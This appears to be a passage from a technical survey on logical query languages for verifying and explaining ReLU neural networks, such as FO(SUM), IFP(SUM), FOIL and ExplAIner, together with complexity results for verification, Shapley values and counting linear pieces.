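According to Grohe and colleagues, linear formulas with universal quantifiers followed by a quantifier-free condition can already express many of the properties studied in verification. Techniques based on linear programming can evaluate them. The formula for weak dependence on feature 2 has this form, so a verifier checks it by looking for values of x1, x2 and z that satisfy both constraints but violate the inequality. A formula with only existential quantifiers leads to the same kind of search, except that a solution makes the formula true. The VNN-LIB format described earlier is in effect a language for such searches.

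Confirming a proposed smallest change also fits this pattern, because the formula for a given r contains only ∀q. Questions that mix the two quantifiers are harder. Suppose the bank approves scores of 0.3 or less and wants to know whether every applicant could get approved by changing only the total debt:

∀x1 ∀x2: if C(x1, x2), then ∃z: C(z, x2) and F(z, x2) ≤ 0.3.

A counterexample to this formula is an applicant for whom every admissible z fails, so checking whether a given applicant is one requires a separate verifier query.

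An algorithm can still decide any formula in the full language, because Alfred Tarski proved that the first-order theory of the real numbers is decidable. The algorithm replaces each use of F with a formula that describes the network, then eliminates the quantifiers. In the bank's question, eliminating z from the part that begins with ∃z leaves 0 ≤ x2 ≤ 0.575. An applicant with a card debt above 0.575 therefore cannot get approved by changing the total debt alone, and the answer to the bank's question is no. The simplified condition is more informative than a single counterexample because it describes all the applicants who can get approved this way.

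However, the algorithms for eliminating quantifiers are notoriously complex. Grohe and colleagues therefore use the black-box language mainly as a yardstick for other languages, though they think it could become practical for particular kinds of question.

### The network as a weighted graph

In the second language, FO(SUM), variables range over the network's units instead of real numbers. E(u, v) means that unit u has a connection to unit v, w(u, v) is the weight of that connection, and b(u) is the bias of u. The names in1, in2 and out refer to the inputs and the output. Besides logical formulas, the language has numerical terms, which use arithmetic, "if … then … else" and sums over all units that meet a condition.

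For a network with two inputs and one hidden layer, the output at (val1, val2) is:

b(out) + Σ over all u with E(u, out) of w(u, out) · ReLU(b(u) + w(in1, u)·val1 + w(in2, u)·val2)

ReLU(t) can be expressed in the language as "if t > 0 then t else 0". In the example network, the sum has one term for each hidden unit, and the terms equal 0.8 and −0.2 at a. For a network with two hidden layers, the expression inside ReLU contains another sum of the same kind. Each network depth therefore needs its own formula, and each added layer makes the formula longer.

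FO(SUM) is a simplified model of SQL. A database can store the units and their biases in one table and the connections and their weights in another. A query can then compute a layer by joining the tables and adding up the products for each unit.

The language can also express questions about the network's internal structure, such as whether a unit z is useless at a given input. Let eval be the term for the output, and let eval′ be the same term with the condition u ≠ z added to its sum. Unit z is useless if |eval − eval′| < ε. At input a, removing unit 1 from the example network changes the output by 0.8 and removing unit 2 changes it by 0.2, so neither is useless for ε = 0.15.

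This answer depends on how the network is built. Replacing unit 1 with eight copies, each with an output weight of 0.25, doesn't change the function the network computes. But each copy adds only 0.1 to the output at a, so all eight count as useless. A query is model-agnostic if it has the same answer for any two networks that compute the same function. Every query in the black-box language is model-agnostic, but the test for useless units is not.

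### What each language can express

A language can express a question if it has one formula that gives the right answer for every network of the relevant kind. The main results of Grohe and colleagues, which they presented at the database theory conference ICDT in 2025, lead to these answers for four questions:

| Question | Linear black-box language | FO(SUM), depth known | FO(SUM), any depth |
|---|---|---|---|
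| Is F(0, 0) = 0? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Is 0.35 the smallest change in x1 that moves the output by 0.5 at a? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Is the average output over the unit square 0? | No | Yes | No |
| Are there more than a million units in the first hidden layer? | No | Yes | Yes |

Black-box languages cannot express the average, even with multiplication. For example, no formula can express whether the integral of a one-input network from 0 to 1 is 0. The proof turns this into a question about comparing the sizes of two finite sets. First-order logic cannot make that comparison, because a formula with a fixed number of quantifiers can't distinguish large sets of equal size from large sets whose sizes differ by one. A theorem from database theory extends this limit to formulas that also use arithmetic on real numbers.

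Two finite sets of points between 0 and 1 with no point in common can be encoded as a function that is zero except for a triangular tooth at each point, pointing up for the first set and down for the second. The teeth all have the same width and height and don't overlap, so the function's integral is 0 exactly when the sets are the same size. The black-box language can define this function from the two sets but cannot express that the sets are the same size, so it cannot express that the integral is 0 either.

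The obstacle is that the number of linear pieces has no limit. If the user knew that a one-input network had at most ten pieces, a formula in the full language could identify the breakpoints and add up the areas between them. No formula of fixed length can do this for every number of pieces.

### Shapley values

The result for integrals also rules out Shapley values that average over a continuous distribution. With one feature uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, v(∅) is the integral of F from 0 to 1 and v({1}) is F(a). The Shapley value is therefore

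φ1 = F(a) − ∫F.

The black-box language has no formula for φ1. If it did, a user could test whether the integral is 0 by setting a = 0 and asking whether φ1 = F(0), but the language cannot express that test. The same holds for any larger number of independent features, because a network may ignore all features except the first, and the ignored features don't change φ1.

The difficulty comes from averaging over infinitely many inputs, not from Shapley's formula. With a baseline of (0, 0), the Shapley value of feature 1 is

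φ1 = ½·(F(a1, 0) − F(0, 0)) + ½·(F(a1, a2) − F(0, a2)),

which the linear black-box language can express. At a, it gives −0.1, as before. If the user averages over 100 fixed background rows instead, the formula is longer but still linear. For a fixed number of features, the language can also express the values based on guarantees, because testing whether a set of features is sufficient takes only universal quantifiers.

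FO(SUM) can express integrals because a formula can compute the breakpoints from the units' weights and biases. With x2 fixed at 0.6, the example becomes a one-input network with hidden units ReLU(x1 − 0.4) and ReLU(x1 − 0.6). A unit u in the first layer switches where x1 = −b(u)/w(in1, u), which gives breakpoints at 0.4 and 0.6. A formula can find neighbouring breakpoints, compute the output at each, and add up the areas between them. The area is 0 from x1 = 0 to 0.4, 0.04 from 0.4 to 0.6, and 0.24 from 0.6 to 1. The total, 0.28, is the value of v({2}) given in the last section for independent uniform inputs. Several units may share a breakpoint, so the formula divides each area by the number of times it would otherwise count it.

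For more inputs or layers, Grohe and colleagues use a general description of the network's linear pieces. They show that FO(SUM) can express Shapley values when the depth and number of features are fixed and the features are independent and uniform over intervals. The constraint x2 ≤ x1 makes the features dependent, so this result doesn't cover it. The approach would probably still work for a uniform distribution over the triangle, because a linear constraint only cuts the pieces into smaller ones with flat sides.

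### Why FO(SUM) needs to know the depth

If network depth is unlimited, FO(SUM) can express only those model-agnostic yes-or-no questions that have the same answer for every network. For example, it cannot express whether F(0) = 0, even though one run of the network is enough to check this. These limits arise because a formula can depend only on the parts of the graph within some fixed distance of each unit, and on how often each kind of surrounding occurs.

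This prevents a model-agnostic formula from distinguishing between any two one-input networks, N1 and N2. Suppose a large network contains two long chains of units that pass their values along unchanged, with N1 in the middle of the upper chain and N2 in the middle of the lower chain. The upper chain connects to the output with weight 1 and the lower chain with weight 0, so the large network computes the same function as N1. If N1 and N2 swap places, it computes the same function as N2. But if the chains are long enough, the formula has the same truth value before and after the swap, because the surroundings of every unit look the same. A model-agnostic formula must therefore also have the same truth value for N1 and N2. Since these could be any two one-input networks, the formula is either true for all of them or false for all of them.

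The proof in the preprint doesn't mention that each chain needs a parallel chain to carry the negative part of the value, since a ReLU passes on only positive numbers and zero. The omission doesn't affect the argument.

### From real numbers to units

When the depth is known, FO(SUM) can express every question in the linear black-box language. This is the main theorem of Grohe and colleagues, who paraphrase it as "SQL can verify neural networks". The result is surprising because the black-box language can refer to every real number, whereas FO(SUM) has variables only for the units. The proof divides the infinitely many possible values into finitely many cells and identifies each cell by a list of units.

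Take the question that the solver answered earlier, whether the example network can output −0.1 or less when x2 = 0.6. With x for the first feature and y for the output, the question is whether some x and y satisfy 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, y = F(x, 0.6) and y ≤ −0.1. The construction goes as follows:

1. Compute the linear pieces, layer by layer. Here they lie on the lines y = 0, y = 2x − 0.8 and y = x − 0.2.
2. Add the lines from the question, which are x = 0, x = 1 and y = −0.1.
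3. Mark on the x-axis where the sloping and horizontal lines cross one another, as well as the positions of the vertical lines. This gives the points 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.35, 0.4, 0.6 and 1. These seven points and the eight intervals around them are the cells of the x-axis.
4. Above each of these cells, the lines never change their order, so they divide the strip above it into a stack of smaller cells. Within each smaller cell, every condition in the question is either true throughout or false throughout.
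5. Select the smaller cells in which all the conditions are true. To evaluate ∃y, keep the cells of the x-axis that have a selected cell above them. To evaluate ∃x, check whether any are left.

In this case none are left, so the answer is again no. For a universal quantifier, the method swaps the selected and unselected cells, carries out the existential step and swaps them again. This works because a condition holds for every y exactly when there is no y for which it fails. A question with more variables needs a space with more dimensions, but the procedure is the same.

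The resulting formulas are likely to be very complex. Grohe and colleagues suggest that a database could compute the cells in advance and store them as a kind of index, so that many queries could reuse them. They leave open whether the theorem extends to black-box questions with multiplication, and what happens with activation functions other than ReLU.

### Adding recursion

To handle networks of any depth, the 2026 paper by Grohe and colleagues adds recursion to FO(SUM). The resulting language, IFP(SUM), lets a definition refer to itself. For example, it can define the value of every unit in a network with one rule:

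- If u is an input, eval(u) is the given input value.
- If u is the output, eval(u) is b(u) plus the sum of w(v, u)·eval(v) over all v with E(v, u).
- If u is a hidden unit, eval(u) is the ReLU of that same expression.

At first, eval is undefined for every unit. The program then applies the rule repeatedly, filling in any value it can compute and never changing a value once it is set. For the example network at a, the first round sets the inputs to 0.8 and 0.6, the second sets the hidden units to 0.4 and 0.2, and the third sets the output to 0.6. The process always stops because there are finitely many values to fill in. Some algorithms, such as the standard one for shortest paths, are easier to write if the program can overwrite earlier values. Grohe and colleagues prove that a version of the language that allows overwriting can express exactly the same queries.

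Unrestricted recursion can produce enormous numbers. If the first unit in a chain has the value 2 and every later unit squares the value before it, the result after n steps is 2^(2^n), which has more than 2^n binary digits. The scalar fragment of IFP(SUM) prevents this by not allowing programs to multiply two recursively defined values or divide by such a value. The rule for eval is still allowed because it multiplies each recursive value only by a given weight.

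Programs in the scalar fragment run in time polynomial in the size of the network. Conversely, the fragment can express every model-agnostic question that a computer can answer in polynomial time, provided that the weights are not too large. This condition applies after merging hidden units that have the same bias and incoming weights, and therefore the same value, and adding up their outgoing weights. The eight copies of unit 1, for example, would become a single unit with an output weight of 2 again. The numerators and denominators of the remaining weights may grow only polynomially with the number of remaining units.

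The condition is necessary because the language is weak at general computation with large numbers. For example, it cannot express whether F(1) is an even whole number, although a computer can check this quickly. Limiting the original weights would not help, since 1,000 parallel units whose connections all have weight 1 can replace one connection of weight 1,000. Merging those units restores the large weight. Merging also allows the remaining units to be ordered, and the Immerman–Vardi theorem states that logic with recursion can express every polynomial-time question about ordered structures.

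Adding recursion still doesn't make every linear black-box question expressible. One of the simplest, ∃x: F(x) ≠ 0, is NP-hard for networks of unlimited depth, even those with a single input, so the scalar fragment cannot express it unless P = NP. Grohe and colleagues conjecture that full IFP(SUM) also cannot express some linear black-box questions.

Grohe and colleagues describe a more powerful extension that can express all of them. It repeatedly transforms the network into a new structure and can add elements along the way, such as one for each linear piece. The number of rounds grows only in proportion to the network's depth, but each round can make the structure much larger. They call the extension something of a "nuclear option" because, with no limit on the rounds, it can carry out any computation on networks with rational weights.

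### Languages for yes-or-no features

A formula in the black-box language works only for a fixed number of features, because F takes a fixed number of inputs. In 2021, Arenas, Barceló and co-authors introduced FOIL (first-order interpretability logic), which removes this restriction for models whose features and predictions are all yes or no. Its variables stand for partial instances, in which each feature is 1, 0 or ⊥ (unspecified). Pos(x) means that x specifies every feature and the model classifies it as positive. The relation x ⊆ y means that y agrees with x on every feature that x specifies.

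These two relations are enough to define abductive explanations, the minimal sufficient sets described earlier. For an instance x with a positive prediction, the definitions are:

- Full(x), meaning that x specifies every feature: ∀y: if x ⊆ y, then y ⊆ x.
- AllPos(y), meaning that every way of completing y gives a positive prediction: ∀z: if y ⊆ z and Full(z), then Pos(z).
- Sufficient(x, y): Full(x), y ⊆ x and AllPos(y).
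- Abductive(x, y): Sufficient(x, y), and there is no z other than y with z ⊆ y and Sufficient(x, z).

For negative predictions, a similar predicate, AllNeg, replaces AllPos. Suppose a model predicts positive if feature 1 is 1 or if features 2 and 3 are both 1. For the instance (1, 1, 1), the formula gives the abductive explanations (1, ⊥, ⊥) and (⊥, 1, 1).

A user might want only the smallest explanation, (1, ⊥, ⊥). Arenas and colleagues prove that no FOIL formula expresses minimum abductive explanations in general, even if the models are decision trees. Their proof uses a larger version of the same example. The model is positive if all the features in one block are 1 or all those in another block are 1. Every feature of the instance is 1, so each block is an abductive explanation. If the blocks are the same size, both explanations are minimum, but if the second block has one more feature,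 only the first explanation is. A formula with a fixed number of nested quantifiers cannot distinguish these two cases once the blocks are large enough. FOIL fails here because first-order logic cannot count, which is also why the black-box language cannot express integrals.

### ExplAIner and Opt-FOIL

ExplAIner, which Arenas and colleagues introduced in July 2026, adds a relation that compares how many features two partial instances specify. This relation makes it possible to define a minimum abductive explanation as a sufficient y such that no sufficient z specifies fewer features. The relation cannot replace ⊆, because it does not depend on which features an instance specifies or what their values are.

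FOIL also allows any number of alternations between ∀ and ∃, which can make a query extremely hard to answer. ExplAIner limits them by building formulas in three layers:

- Atomic formulas compare partial instances by content or size and do not refer to the model. They may use quantifiers freely.
- Quantified formulas can also use AllPos and AllNeg. They can use ∃ freely, but ∀ may range only over partial instances that specify a single feature.
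- Complete ExplAIner formulas combine quantified formulas with "and", "or" and "not".

These rules sometimes require an indirect definition. For example, a feature is relevant if there is a sufficient set containing it for which every smaller set is insufficient, but the layers do not allow "there is" followed by "every" in this way. Arenas and colleagues instead ask for a sufficient set that stops being sufficient when the feature is removed. Any minimal sufficient set inside it must contain the feature, since otherwise the larger set would have stayed sufficient without it. The two definitions are therefore equivalent, but the second uses only ∃. ExplAIner can also define contrastive explanations, necessary features, and the smallest number of features whose change reverses the prediction.

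An ExplAIner formula checks whether a proposed explanation is correct. Arenas and colleagues define another language, Opt-FOIL, for finding explanations. Its queries have the form min[condition, order], where the condition comes from the quantified layer and the order comes from the atomic layer. The order determines which explanations are better. When the condition is "y is sufficient", ordering by ⊆ gives an abductive explanation, and ordering by the number of specified features gives a minimum one. A user can also write a custom order, for example one that disregards gender when comparing explanations.

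To answer such a query, the algorithm finds any explanation that meets the condition, then keeps looking for a better one until none exists. It builds each explanation one feature at a time, using a SAT solver (a program that decides whether a formula with yes-or-no variables can be true) to check whether some suitable explanation extends the choices made so far. For the instance (1, 1, 1) in the three-feature example, it would first find (1, 1, 1), then (1, 1, ⊥) and finally (1, ⊥, ⊥), where it stops because nothing smaller is sufficient. Arenas and colleagues prove that for any order the language allows, the number of improvements grows only polynomially with the number of features.

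This guarantee assumes that AllPos and AllNeg are easy to check, as they are for decision trees and some kinds of logical circuit. In a neural network, each check is itself a verification problem. The languages also have no built-in way to exclude impossible inputs. One solution would be to restrict AllPos and AllNeg to admissible completions. The guarantee should still hold if these restricted checks are easy, although Arenas and colleagues do not discuss this.

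### Which of these languages run in practice

Verifiers are the most developed tools for neural networks with numerical features, but they directly answer only questions without alternating quantifiers. Grohe and colleagues cite two other approaches to implementation. SQL4NN, which Gerarts, Steegmans and Van den Bussche presented at a 2025 workshop, evaluates FO(SUM) queries by running SQL on a stored network. Earlier languages by Arenas and co-authors for decision trees use SAT solvers.

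A fairly short SQL query can evaluate a network or test for useless units. Answering an arbitrary black-box question in SQL would require the whole construction with cells, and the 2024 preprint left open how useful such queries could be in practice. The 2026 paper still names finding good implementation strategies as the main challenge for networks of fixed depth.

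## How hard the questions are to answer

The amount of computation an exact answer takes depends largely on how many linear pieces a network can have. In a network with one hidden layer, each unit switches along a single flat border. With two features, the borders are straight lines, and n lines divide the plane into at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 pieces. The example network has two units and reaches the limit of four pieces. A layer of 100 units allows at most 5,051 pieces with two features, about 79 million with five, and about 7 × 10^20 with twenty.

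For L hidden layers of at most n units each and d features, the number of pieces grows at most in proportion to n^(L·d). This bound is polynomial in n when L and d are fixed, but it grows exponentially with L and with d.

A sawtooth shows that depth alone can produce exponentially many pieces. Take one feature x between 0 and 1 and a layer of two units that computes

T(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5).

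The output T(x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at x = 1, which makes one tooth with two linear pieces. A second layer of the same kind computes T(T(x)). T(x) covers the whole range from 0 to 1 once as it rises and again as it falls, so T(T(x)) has two teeth. Each further layer doubles the number of teeth, and 20 layers with 40 units in total give 1,048,576 pieces. A single layer of 40 units gives at most 41, because each unit adds at most one breakpoint.

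ExactLine, the algorithm that finds every breakpoint along a line, would have to list all the pieces of this sawtooth, even though the network has only one feature. A cleverer algorithm might answer a particular question without listing them, but for some basic questions there is probably no algorithm that is always fast.

### One feature is enough

In January 2026, Grohe and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network's output is nonzero for at least one input, even if the network takes only a single number as input. Adrian Wurm had earlier proved this for networks whose number of inputs is not limited. The problem is also in NP, and therefore NP-complete, because an activation pattern is enough to verify a "yes" answer. Linear programming can check whether any input with that pattern gives a nonzero output.

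The proof turns a logical formula into a network. The formula has n yes-or-no variables and consists of clauses joined by "and". Each clause joins three variables or negated variables by "or". Deciding whether some choice of values makes such a formula true is a standard NP-complete problem known as 3-SAT. The network's single input x, written in binary, encodes a choice for all n variables at once. With two variables, x = 0.5 is 0.10 in binary, so the first variable is true and the second is false. The network then works in three stages:

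1. It reads the digits. Let clip(z) = ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1), which limits z to the range from 0 to 1. The first digit is clip(2^(n−1)·(2x − 1) + 1). Subtracting this digit from 2x moves the next digit to the front, and later layers repeat the step.
2. It evaluates the formula, using 1 − a for "not a", the larger value for "or" and the smaller value for "and". ReLUs can compute these, since max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a).
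3. It outputs ReLU(2v − 1), where v is the value of the formula.

If some choice makes the formula true, the matching x gives v = 1 and an output of 1. The last stage handles inputs that don't encode a choice. For example, with two variables, the network decodes both digits of x = 0.375 as 0.5. The contradiction "X1 and not X1" then has the value 0.5, so the output would not be 0 without the last stage. If the formula's value is above 0.5, every clause contains a term above 0.5, and rounding each digit to the nearer of 0 and 1 makes all those terms true. A formula that can never be true therefore has a value of at most 0.5 for every x, which the last stage turns into an output of 0.

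This makes it NP-hard to decide whether the only feature of a deep network has any effect on its output. A program that could decide this quickly could also be used to check quickly whether a network is ever nonzero. The check starts by running the network once at x = 0. If the output is not 0, the answer is yes. If it is 0, the network is nonzero somewhere exactly when changing x can change the output, which the program can decide. The problem is still NP-hard when x is limited to the range from 0 to 1, because all the encoded choices lie in that range.

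Approximating the answer is also hard. When the network built from the formula outputs 0 at x = 0, the output range of its feature is either 0 or 1. Estimating the range with an error of at most 0.4 would distinguish these cases and so solve 3-SAT. Similarly, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that for networks with many features, approximating the largest output within any constant factor is NP-hard, even with one hidden layer.

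### What the polynomial-time claim holds fixed

A simple formula in the linear black-box language, ∃x: F(x) ≠ 0, expresses whether a network's output is ever nonzero. Grohe and colleagues remarked in their 2024 paper that black-box queries on ReLU networks are in principle computable in polynomial time, but if that were true for networks of every depth, P would equal NP.

The remark relies on a known result about first-order logic over the real numbers. For a fixed query, evaluation takes time polynomial in the length of a quantifier-free formula that describes F. The exponential part of the running time comes mainly from the number of variables and quantifiers, which are constant when the query is fixed.

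Depth affects the length of the formula that describes F. Each layer of the sawtooth uses the previous layer's output twice, so if 20 layers are described in terms of x alone, x appears about a million times. Giving each hidden unit its own variable keeps the formula short, but each of these variables needs an existential quantifier, so the number of quantifiers grows with the network. The remark is therefore correct if the depth is fixed, while the NP-hardness result is for networks whose depth can grow. The number of features is fixed in both cases, since F in the black-box language takes a fixed number of inputs.

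The table shows how hard two questions are to answer, depending on which quantities are allowed to grow. Every row allows the number of units per layer to grow.

| What else may grow | Does a given feature have any effect? | Does the output ever exceed a given threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Number of features, one hidden layer | Polynomial time | NP-hard |
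| Number of features, two hidden layers | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Depth, one feature | NP-hard | NP-hard |

If the network has one hidden layer, a program can test whether a feature has an effect without checking each piece. It groups the units that switch along the same border and adds up how much the slopes change there. If the slope for the feature changes at any border within the admissible inputs, the feature has an effect. If it never changes, the slope is the same everywhere, so the program needs to compute it at only one point.

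The threshold question is harder because it depends on the combined effect of many units. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that this question is NP-hard even for a network with one hidden layer and one output. Earlier proofs needed either many layers or more outputs than inputs. A second hidden layer makes the effect question just as hard. Adding the unit ReLU(F − t) after the original output F gives a network that is 0 everywhere unless F exceeds the threshold t somewhere, so testing each feature for an effect would answer the threshold question.

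Stargalla and colleagues found the same divide in deciding whether a network has more than one piece, which takes polynomial time with one hidden layer and is NP-hard with two.

Polynomial time with a fixed number of features can still be too slow. Going through all the pieces takes time proportional to about n^(L·d). Froese and colleagues show that, even for one hidden layer, there is unlikely to be an algorithm that keeps d out of the exponent of n, with a running time such as 2^d·n². They reduce from the problem of finding k mutually connected points in a graph, which has no known algorithm of this kind. Under the exponential time hypothesis, which says that 3-SAT needs exponential time, going through all the pieces is essentially optimal in the worst case. Likewise, with the number of features fixed, the exponent has to grow with the number of layers.

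### Sufficient sets and quantifiers

Deciding whether a set of features is sufficient is in coNP, the class of problems for which one can quickly verify a "no" answer given the right evidence, in this case a counterexample. By the threshold result, the problem is coNP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer, if the number of free features can grow.

For a network of fixed depth, the difficulty of a query depends more on the number of free features than on the total number. To decide whether a feature is necessary, a verifier frees only that feature, and the number of pieces along the resulting line is polynomial. To prove that a small set of features is sufficient, it has to free nearly all the features. The deletion algorithm's queries therefore get harder, at least in the worst case, as it frees more features.

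Finding a minimal sufficient set takes one check per feature. Finding a minimum one, with the fewest features of all, involves questions such as whether a sufficient set of five features exists. Even if someone names five features, confirming that they are sufficient requires a coNP check. The question therefore has the form "there is a set such that for every input…", which puts it in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Each level allows one more alternation between "there is" and "for every". NP and coNP form the first level, and most researchers believe that every level contains problems harder than any in the levels below.

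In the last section, the bank asked whether every applicant could get approved by changing only the total debt. This question also belongs to the second level when the network's size can grow, because it has the form "for every applicant there is a total debt…".

### Integrals and Shapley values

Grohe points out that deciding whether the average output over an interval is nonzero is NP-hard for deep networks with one input. This follows from the network built from a 3-SAT formula. Its output is never negative, so its average from 0 to 1 is 0 only if the output is 0 throughout.

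The same is true of Shapley values that average over a uniform distribution, since with one feature we can use them to tell whether the average is 0, as the last section showed. Depth can thus make a Shapley value hard to compute even when there is only one feature.

A finite background sample removes this difficulty. With n features and 100 background rows, a program can compute every v(S) exactly by running the network 100 × 2^n times. For a fixed number of features, the total running time is therefore proportional to the time of one run, however deep the network is. The general problem is #P-hard because the number of features can grow. For some models, a program can get around this by adding up the 2^n terms without listing them.

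Linear models are the simplest case, since a feature's contribution is the same for every set. Boetius and colleagues also name tree-based and additive models as classes with efficient exact methods. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) extends exact computation to tensor networks, which represent a huge table of outputs as a product of small arrays of numbers. In a tensor train, a kind that is easier to handle, the arrays form a chain. Each feature has a small matrix that depends on its value, and the output is the product

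A1(x1)·A2(x2)·…·An(xn),

where the first matrix has a single row and the last a single column.

If the features are independent, v(S) is a product of the same form, in which each known feature keeps its matrix, Ai(xi), and each unknown feature gets its average matrix, Āi. A program can then add up v(S) for all sets of the same size at once. The total over sets of k features is the coefficient of t^k in the product of the matrices Āi + t·Ai(xi), so the program multiplies n matrices instead of computing 2^n separate terms.

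The example from Létoffé and colleagues fits this pattern. Its model outputs 1 if x1 = 1 and otherwise outputs g, which is −0.5 for x2 = 0 and 1.5 for x2 = 1. Let A1 be the row (x1, 1 − x1) and A2 the column with entries 1 and g. The averages of A1 and A2 have entries (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0.5), and their product is 0.75, the value of v(∅) computed earlier. Replacing the average of A2 with its value at x2 = 1 gives v({2}) = 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25.

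Several processors can multiply different parts of the chain at the same time. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* shows that for tensor trains the parallel running time grows only as a power of the logarithm of the input's size. The results also cover binarized neural networks, whose weights and activations have only two possible values. If the width and a measure of sparsity are fixed, computing SHAP values for these networks is tractable however large they are. These results help someone who can choose the model in advance, but they don't give a fast method for an ordinary ReLU network that a bank has already trained.

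### The cost of each language

Data complexity is the cost of answering one fixed question as the network, or other model, grows. It treats the length of the question as a constant, which suits a bank that asks the same question about many models. The known bounds for the languages in the last section are:

| Language | Models | Data complexity | In plain words |
|---|---|---|---|
| FO(SUM) | Neural networks | Uniform TC0 | A fixed number of parallel steps |
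| Scalar IFP(SUM) | Neural networks | Polynomial time | No exponential search |
| FOIL | Decision trees | Hard for every level of the polynomial hierarchy | No fixed limit on the alternations |
| ExplAIner | Decision trees and some circuits | Boolean hierarchy | A fixed number of calls to a SAT solver |
| Opt-FOIL | Decision trees and some circuits | FP^NP | A polynomial number of calls to a SAT solver |

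TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve. Each gate in these circuits computes "and", "or" or "not", or tests whether at least a given number of its inputs are 1. "Uniform" means that a very simple program can construct the circuit for each input size. Such circuits can add long lists of numbers, multiply and divide, which is all the arithmetic FO(SUM) needs.

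By the main theorem of the 2024 paper, FO(SUM) can express the linear black-box questions when the depth and the number of features are fixed. Those questions, including whether the output is ever nonzero, are therefore also in uniform TC0. Grohe finds this remarkable because the question about nonzero output resembles satisfiability for Boolean circuits, which is already hard at depth 3. The Boolean circuits, however, may have any number of inputs.

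The low data complexity of FO(SUM) doesn't guarantee fast answers. A formula with ten variables that range over 300 units has about 6 × 10^24 combinations of values. This number is polynomial in the number of units, but a database would take far too long to try them all.

Scalar IFP(SUM) queries can be evaluated in polynomial time, even though adding and dividing fractions can produce enormous denominators. Grohe and colleagues prove that the restrictions on recursive multiplication and division keep the numbers short enough.

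Arenas and colleagues show that for every level of the polynomial hierarchy, there is a fixed FOIL formula that is at least as hard to evaluate as any problem in that level. This holds even on decision trees, which people usually consider easy to interpret.

Questions in ExplAIner's atomic layer, which doesn't refer to the model, take polynomial time. Those in the quantified layer are in NP, and some are NP-complete on decision trees. A complete ExplAIner question combines a fixed number of these, which places it in the Boolean hierarchy. For example, the answer to "is feature 1 relevant and feature 2 irrelevant?" is yes if one call to a SAT solver finds a solution and another finds none. Opt-FOIL may need more calls when there are more features. In FP^NP, F stands for function, P for polynomial time and the raised NP for the calls to a solver.

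The bounds for ExplAIner and Opt-FOIL assume that AllPos and AllNeg are easy to check. For a decision tree, a program only has to look for a leaf that has the other prediction and is compatible with the specified features. The bounds also hold for deterministic and decomposable circuits. In these circuits, the inputs of an "and" gate share no features and the inputs of an "or" gate are never true together, so a program can count the positive completions by multiplying at "and" gates and adding at "or" gates. For a neural network, the check is the same as testing whether a set of features is sufficient, which is a coNP problem, so a single SAT call may no longer be enough to answer a question in the quantified layer.

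### Why solvers often finish anyway

Unless P = NP, no algorithm for an NP-hard problem is fast on every network, but most instances that people care about could still be easy. The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 units, so n^(L·d) is 50^30, or about 10^51. Three verifiers still solve every benchmark question about them.

They can do this because they split only on units that can switch within the admissible inputs. With k such units, there are at most 2^k cases, whatever the size of the network, and the user's constraints can reduce k.

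Solvers can also use convexity. A function is convex if it never rises above the straight line between any two points on its graph. Under the constraint x2 ≤ x1, the example network becomes 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) − x1 + x2, which is convex. To find its minimum, a solver can replace the ReLU with a variable h, require h ≥ 0 and h ≥ x1 + x2 − 1, and minimise 2h − x1 + x2. At the minimum, h equals the ReLU, so this linear program gives the exact answer, −1 at (1, 0), without a binary variable. The maximum of a convex function may still be hard to find, because every corner of the admissible region can be a candidate.

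Input-convex networks are convex by design, with non-negative weights after the first layer. Froese and colleagues show that a program can find the steepest slope of such a network for any single feature in polynomial time, if the inputs are unbounded. As a feature increases, the slope of a convex function never falls, so the extreme slopes are at the far ends. The program can compute them by setting all biases to 0 and running the network with that feature at 1 or −1 and the others at 0. For general ReLU networks, finding the steepest slope is NP-hard even with one hidden layer.

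Boetius and colleagues also note that the #P-hardness of computing Shapley values is a worst-case result, which doesn't determine whether a particular value can be computed efficiently. VeriSHAP is fast when a few splits are enough to reach regions where a feature's contribution is nearly linear.

Users can't generally count the pieces first to predict how much computation the analysis will need. Stargalla and colleagues prove that, under common assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can estimate the number of pieces even to within an exponential factor for networks with two or more hidden layers. Under three of the six definitions of a piece, a program can count the pieces using a polynomial amount of memory, but it may need exponential time.

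*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, a July 2026 paper, argues that exact verification of ReLU networks can stay hard even when random noise is added to the weights. A trained network may therefore be hard to analyse even if its weights are not precisely chosen. Some hard networks do need precise weights. The network built from a 3-SAT formula, for example, needs weights as large as 2^n, which training would be unlikely to produce. If every hard network depended on such exact choices, a little noise would make them all easy, which could explain the success of solvers. Researchers have used this kind of argument to explain why the simplex method for linear programs is fast in practice despite its exponential worst case.
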